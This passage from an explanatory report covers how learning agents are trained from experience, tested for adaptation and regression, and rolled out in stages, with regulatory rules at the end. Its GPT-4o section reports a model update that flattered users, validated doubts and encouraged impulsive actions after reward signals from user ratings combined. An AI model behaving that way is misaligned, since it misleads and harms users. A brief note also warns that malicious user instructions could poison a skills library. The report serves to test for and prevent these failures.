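| GPT-5.2 with skills | 44.0% | 17.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 with skills | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 with skills and weight training | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

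Skills helped both models, but they helped Kimi-K2.5, the open model on which Cursor built Composer 2, more than GPT-5.2. Kimi-K2.5 started well below GPT-5.2 on this benchmark. In part 2, skills raised the number of files Kimi-K2.5 passed from 28 to 52 out of 154, and adding weight training raised it to 80. In part 1, where file tasks involve many connected steps, skills alone made no difference to its file results.

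A written rule seems to be enough when the model doesn't know what the user wants, but training seems necessary when it knows the rule and often leaves out a step. In one example, Kimi-K2.5 with skills used the right date format in a log entry but omitted a required field. After weight training, it included everything.

Xia and colleagues did not test weight training without skills, so the experiment doesn't show that the two methods depend on each other. They tested the full system on only one model. Weight training made Kimi-K2.5 better at producing files but slightly worse at multiple-choice questions. On the hardest days of part 1, all five versions performed similarly badly.

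The benchmark probably makes learning easier than ordinary use would. When the agent gets a date wrong, for example, the feedback gives the exact format required, which few users would do. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the tasks themselves instead of collecting them from real sessions, and that the size of the gains may not carry over to products.

They also tried skills alone in a 23-stage program that automates research, from the initial idea to a finished paper. The share of stages that needed a retry fell from 10.5% to 7.9%, and the average number of revision cycles fell from 2.0 to 1.2. The number of completed stages rose from 18 out of 19 to all 19.

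### Newer evidence on memory and weight updates

An agent can also learn a good deal with its weights fixed. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave an agent an external memory and tested it on tasks governed by about 700 policy documents. The comparison agent could search the documents but didn't learn from its attempts. When the learning agent was told only whether each finished attempt was correct, its success rate was 1.6 times as high as the comparison agent's. When it was given corrections after each attempt, its success rate was 2.6 times as high, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the comparison agent never solved. Part of this gain came from retaining solutions from one trial to the next, so it is weaker evidence of how well the agent would handle unfamiliar requests.

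*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) updates an agent's weights from live conversations. It uses a user's reply or a program's output to learn both how well the last action went and how it should have been different. A reply such as "you should have checked the file first" contains both kinds of information. The second kind is rarer but gives more detailed guidance. A separate server handles the training, so the agent can keep working.

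*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to train a model on its live use. The company that trains a model usually can't access the computers where customers use it, and feedback comes as comments or error messages, not numerical rewards. The method extracts written lessons from recorded use and trains them into the model. The company then redeploys the updated model to collect more experience.

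Cursor and SpaceXAI also trained Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including real interactions between developers and agents. Training on such records doesn't require a live loop, so it doesn't show that Grok models receive updates every few hours.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), a direct comparison published in November, suggests combining the two approaches. It reports signs that reinforcement learning can improve how an agent uses its stored experience, which fits MetaClaw's results. But this finding concerns rewards a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests, and much of what users want can't be checked this way.

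One advantage of skills over weight updates is that people can read them. If a skill turns out to be harmful, an engineer can delete it without changing the rest of the library. A bad lesson in the weights is harder to find, and restoring an earlier checkpoint also removes everything useful the model has learned since. *Learning on the Job* adds that every weight update needs a new round of evaluation and safety checks, which many organisations can't afford. Skills need checking too, particularly if they come from users' conversations, because one user's mistaken or malicious instruction could otherwise end up in every later prompt.

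## Testing an adapted agent and releasing an update to every copy

Before releasing a new version of an adaptive agent, an operator needs to know whether it still adapts and whether it fails more often than the old one. An average score is a poor guide to either. A policy that does moderately well on every floor without adapting can have the same average as one that starts badly on each floor and then learns. A hundred trials can easily be too few to reveal an increase in failures that would matter across a large fleet.

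### Showing that an agent adapts

Testers can start by plotting an agent's performance against time spent in new conditions. The line should rise if the agent is adapting and stay flat if its policy merely tolerates variation. But performance can also improve for other reasons, such as stiff joints loosening as they warm up. Clearing the agent's memory partway through helps separate these explanations, because only the improvement that depends on memory should disappear. The table gives invented scores for three robots on an unfamiliar, slippery floor.

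| Robot | First 5 seconds | After a minute | After a minute, memory just cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust policy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Adaptive policy | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Robust policy, joints stiff when cold | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The adaptive policy starts out worse than the robust one, so a robot that spends only a few seconds on each floor would perform better with the robust policy.

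The robot should be standing still when the engineer clears its memory, because clearing it mid-stride might make the robot stumble even if it had learned nothing about the floor. If the agent adapts by changing its weights, the engineer can run the equivalent test by restoring the weights it started with.

### Recovery after a change

For tests in which conditions change partway through, Run and Ding recommend reporting performance before the change, just after it and during the recovery. Recovery time is the number of steps the agent takes to get close to the return of a policy that is given the current conditions. An engineer can train such a policy in simulation, where the software can supply the true friction or load.

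Dynamic regret adds up how far the agent falls short of that informed policy:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J_t^{*}-J_t\big)$$

Here $J_t$ is the agent's performance at step $t$, and $J_t^{*}$ is what the informed policy would achieve under the conditions at that step.

Suppose agent A scores 0.6 points per step below the informed policy for 10 steps after each change, then matches it. Agent B always scores 0.1 points per step below it. If conditions change every 50 steps, A's regret per change is 6 and B's is 5, so B is better. If they change every 200 steps, A's regret is still 6 but B's is 20, so A is better. Recovery time alone would have favoured A in both cases. Regret can also be misleadingly low if the informed policy is badly trained.

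An engineer can also find out why an agent recovers slowly from a change by running a copy of it with all memory from before the change deleted. Suppose the agent scores 0.60, the copy 0.90 and the informed policy 0.92. Old memories then account for 0.30 of the agent's 0.32 shortfall, so teaching it to walk better on the new floor would help very little.

### Deliberately outdated memories

Run and Ding also propose giving an agent outdated memories on purpose. Their measure compares its performance with valid memories alone and with outdated ones added:

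$$S_{\text{stale}}=J(\text{valid})-J(\text{valid}+\text{stale})$$

For example, a robot on a wet floor might score 0.85 with a short record of walking there. If adding a record of fast walking on the same floor when dry lowers the score to 0.60, the sensitivity is 0.25.

The two runs must otherwise match, including in their starting position and amount of recent evidence. Adding the outdated dry-floor record also makes the memory longer, which could do harm by itself, so Run and Ding suggest a control with neutral material of the same length. The dry-floor record should come from a successful run, because an agent can easily ignore a bad example. The engineer can then lengthen that record while keeping the wet-floor evidence fixed. If recovery takes longer as the record grows, the old evidence is outweighing the new.

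An agent that uses only recent experience would pass this test, so the engineer should also check how quickly the agent readapts once the floor is dry again.

### Unfamiliar machines and tasks

An agent can still do well on new examples through memorisation if those examples closely resemble the ones it trained on. Run and Ding recommend holding back entire generators, the programs that produce the tasks, as well as individual tasks. A simulated robot with slightly longer legs, from the same program as the training robots, is a much easier test than one from a program that builds bodies differently. They also recommend varying the order of tasks and the timing of changes, since an agent may have learned that the floor always changes after 500 steps.

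Evaluations should report results separately for a new robot of a familiar model, a new robot model and a new family of tasks. In METTA's experiments, for example, success on variations of familiar tasks was a poor predictor of success on new families.

### What 120 trials can show

After training on 96 robots, the phone-packaging policy succeeded in 118 of 120 trials on robots it had not trained on. The observed rate is 98.3%, but the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range:

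$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of trials, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 118 successes in 120 trials, the interval runs from about 94.1% to 99.5%. The robot would fail about once in 17 attempts at the lower end and about once in 200 at the upper end. The simpler textbook interval would run from 96.0%, which is too optimistic, to 100.6%, which is impossible.

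Even the Wilson interval covers only the randomness of individual trials. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that the trials were split equally between two robots, so they give little information about how much robots differ. Suppose the true success rates of robots of this model vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The average of two robots would then have a standard error of 2.1 points from differences between robots, compared with 1.2 points from having only 120 trials. Spreading the same 120 trials across ten robots, with 12 on each, would reduce the error from differences between robots to about 0.9 points.

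### Detecting a small fall in reliability

Suppose the old version succeeds 99% of the time and the new one 98%. If the fleet makes 50,000 runs a day, daily failures double from 500 to 1,000. But in a test of 120 trials each, the old version would fail 1.2 times on average and the new one 2.4 times, and the new version would have about a 35% chance of doing at least as well as the old one.

The number of trials needed for each version is approximately

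$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. With a two-sided 5% significance level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.84.

| True change in success rate | Trials needed per version |
|---|---|
| 99% to 95% | 280 |
| 99% to 97% | 770 |
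| 99% to 98% | 2,300 |
| 99% to 98.8% | 43,000 |

If a trial takes three minutes including the reset, 2,300 trials take 115 hours of robot time.

A series of small losses is especially hard to catch. If each of ten updates lowers the success rate by 0.2 points, detecting the drop from one version to the next would take about 43,000 trials per version, while detecting the total drop from the original to the tenth update would take only 770. An operator should keep an old version as a fixed reference and test each new version against it as well as the previous one.

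A test can miss a real fall in the success rate, so a stricter rule is to release an update only if the data rule out a fall of more than one percentage point. If both versions really succeed 99% of the time, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 1,200 trials per version to have an 80% chance of approving the update. With fewer trials, this rule blocks more good updates, while a rule that blocks updates only when the fall is statistically significant lets more bad ones through.

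Simulation can run thousands of trials with little effort, but they help compare versions only if the simulator ranks them as the real machine does. An engineer can check this by running several older versions both in simulation and on hardware. If four versions succeed 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% of the time in simulation and 60%, 66%, 69% and 75% on hardware, the correlation is 0.99. The simulator overestimates success by about 20 percentage points but is still useful for comparing versions, although four versions is a small sample. With OpenAI's robot hand, one policy scored slightly better than another in simulation but did much worse on the real hand.

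Records from live use are plentiful too, but they need more careful analysis than test trials with a fixed policy. When a learner pools data across users, one user's experience changes how the system treats the others, so Gazi and colleagues warn that methods that assume independent users are generally invalid. Where researchers have worked out a correction, the uncertainty is larger than it would be with independent users.

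### Why a shared update makes failures correlated

Suppose 1,000 robots each train a separate policy, and each new policy has a 1% chance of a serious fault. On average, 10 robots will have a fault after each round of updates, and fewer than 1 round in 500 will leave more than 20 robots with one. If all the robots share one policy with the same 1% chance of a fault, the average is still 10, but there is a 99% chance that no robot has the fault and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

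Twenty spare robots would almost always be enough if the robots ran separate policies, but they wouldn't help with a shared policy because they would run the same faulty version. The fault might also stay hidden until something, such as the first frost of the year, triggers it across the whole fleet at once.

### Releasing an update in stages

The operator can begin with fixed regression tests, a set of tasks that every version has to pass. Cursor runs tests like these before each release of Composer. For an adaptive agent, the tests should include changes during a run and memories written by the previous version, which the new one may interpret differently. The tests miss any failure that nobody thought to include. If developers use the scores to choose among many versions, the scores also overstate how well the chosen version performs.

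In the next stage, the new version receives live sensor readings and calculates actions, but the old version keeps control of the machine. Engineers can look for dangerous commands, slow responses and situations in which the two versions' commands differ. They can't see what the new version's mistakes would have led to. If its commands are wrong once in 1,000 steps, it will look 99.9% correct, though a single uncorrected mistake could ruin a run. This stage is also a weak test of adaptation, because the new version's memory fills with the old version's movements and it can't try an informative movement and learn from the result.

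The new version then takes control of a small first group. Machines chosen at random from different sites and of different ages are more representative than a few well-maintained ones near the developers. A group that handles 1% of the 50,000 daily runs provides 500 runs a day, too few to find rare failures quickly. Even if $n$ independent runs produce no serious accidents, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about $3/n$, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 accident-free runs, or 60 days. A small group can also miss problems between copies. If 1% of robots have the new version and they meet at random, only one meeting in 10,000 involves two of them. If two such robots tend to wait for each other to pass, the problem might not show up until the full release.

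The operator should set stopping thresholds before the release begins, when nobody has a reason to explain away bad results. In the table, the first group has 500 runs a day, and the operator stops the release after 12 failures on the first day or 38 within five days.

| True success rate of the new version | Chance of reaching the first-day limit | Chance of reaching the five-day limit |
|---|---|---|
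| 99% | About 0.5% | About 1% |
| 98% | 30% | 97% |
| 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The first-day limit catches large faults quickly, and the five-day limit catches the smaller fall. These figures assume independent runs and a normal success rate of 99%. If a snowstorm could raise failures in every copy, the operator also needs a similar group running the old version for comparison. An injury should stop the release immediately, whatever the failure count. No threshold can catch harm that nobody measures or that appears after the five days.

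A five-day trial is too long for a system that updates every five hours, because 24 new versions would appear in that time. Heavy use can provide enough test runs within hours, but delayed harm would still take just as long to appear. A robot operator could let a small group of robots keep learning and send a tested version to the rest of the fleet once a week, though improvement would be slower.

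If a threshold is reached, rollback restores the previous version. The operator therefore has to keep that version's weights and the matching controllers, settings and instructions. Rollback can't repair a broken shelf or reach a robot that has lost its connection. It also doesn't delete the records that the faulty version wrote to memory and the training store. Unless someone removes or labels them, the next version may learn the same fault.

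To find them, the operator needs a record of which version chose each action, especially because robots may run different versions at the same time, as *Learning from Fleet Experience* notes. For an adaptive agent, the record should also include its memory or adapted weights, because two robots with the same checkpoint can behave differently after different experiences. These records help explain failures but do not prevent them.

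### GPT-4o: an update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the updated model was too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour.

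An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. The main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Two new signals each give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weights in the total reward | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main reward 80%, one new signal 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Main reward 60%, both new signals 20% each | 0.68 | 0.72 |

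Either new signal alone leaves the honest answer ahead, but adding both makes training favour flattery. Testing the changes separately would miss this.

In OpenAI's tests of the combined update, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

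A larger A/B test would probably not have changed the decision. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the update had trained the model partly on such ratings. The expert testers had little data, but their judgement depended less on the training signal.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions for every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

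According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If OpenAI had kept the update at 1% of users over the weekend, far fewer people would have received it, but with fewer complaints the company might have taken longer to notice the problem.

OpenAI has since said it will treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the A/B results look good. It also plans to add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, an early trial for volunteers. Volunteers may not resemble the people most at risk from flattery, so the trial can't replace the other checks. This information comes from the company's own account, which gives no figures for the test results or the harm to users.

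### Rules for systems that change after approval

Some products need a regulator's approval before sale but keep changing afterward. Requiring a new approval for every update would make frequent learning impractical, but a single approval for all future versions would mean little. The European Union and the United States both let developers describe some changes in advance.

The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in employment and education, to go through a conformity assessment before sale, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. But changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation, according to *Article 43.4*, an unofficial copy on myctrl.tools. The European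 Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the original assessment must have covered those changes.

Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Developers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and take measures against any loops that remain, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. For example, a recruitment tool that learns only from the people an employer hires gets no data on how rejected applicants would have performed. If it wrongly rejects people from one group, it won't get the evidence that could correct the error. The employer could reduce the problem by having people review a random sample of rejected applications.

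These requirements do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products covered by EU safety legislation.

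In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews it along with the device. They can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers when a modification still needs a new submission.

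For example, a plan might allow a manufacturer to retrain a scan-reading program every three months on images from the same type of scanner. It could require a fixed test set and block any update that might have reduced the detection rate by more than one percentage point. The earlier calculations suggest that such a test would need well over a thousand scans from patients with the disease, even if the program already detects 99% of cases.

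Advance plans work best when the developer knows what kind of change to expect, so they suit scheduled retraining better than a system that learns whatever its users teach it. Agents that adapt through memory are harder to classify because their behaviour changes while their weights stay the same. Recital 128 of the EU AI Act describes continued learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions, which could plausibly include these agents. A cautious provider would therefore describe the limits of that adaptation in the original documentation and test the agent throughout the range they allow.
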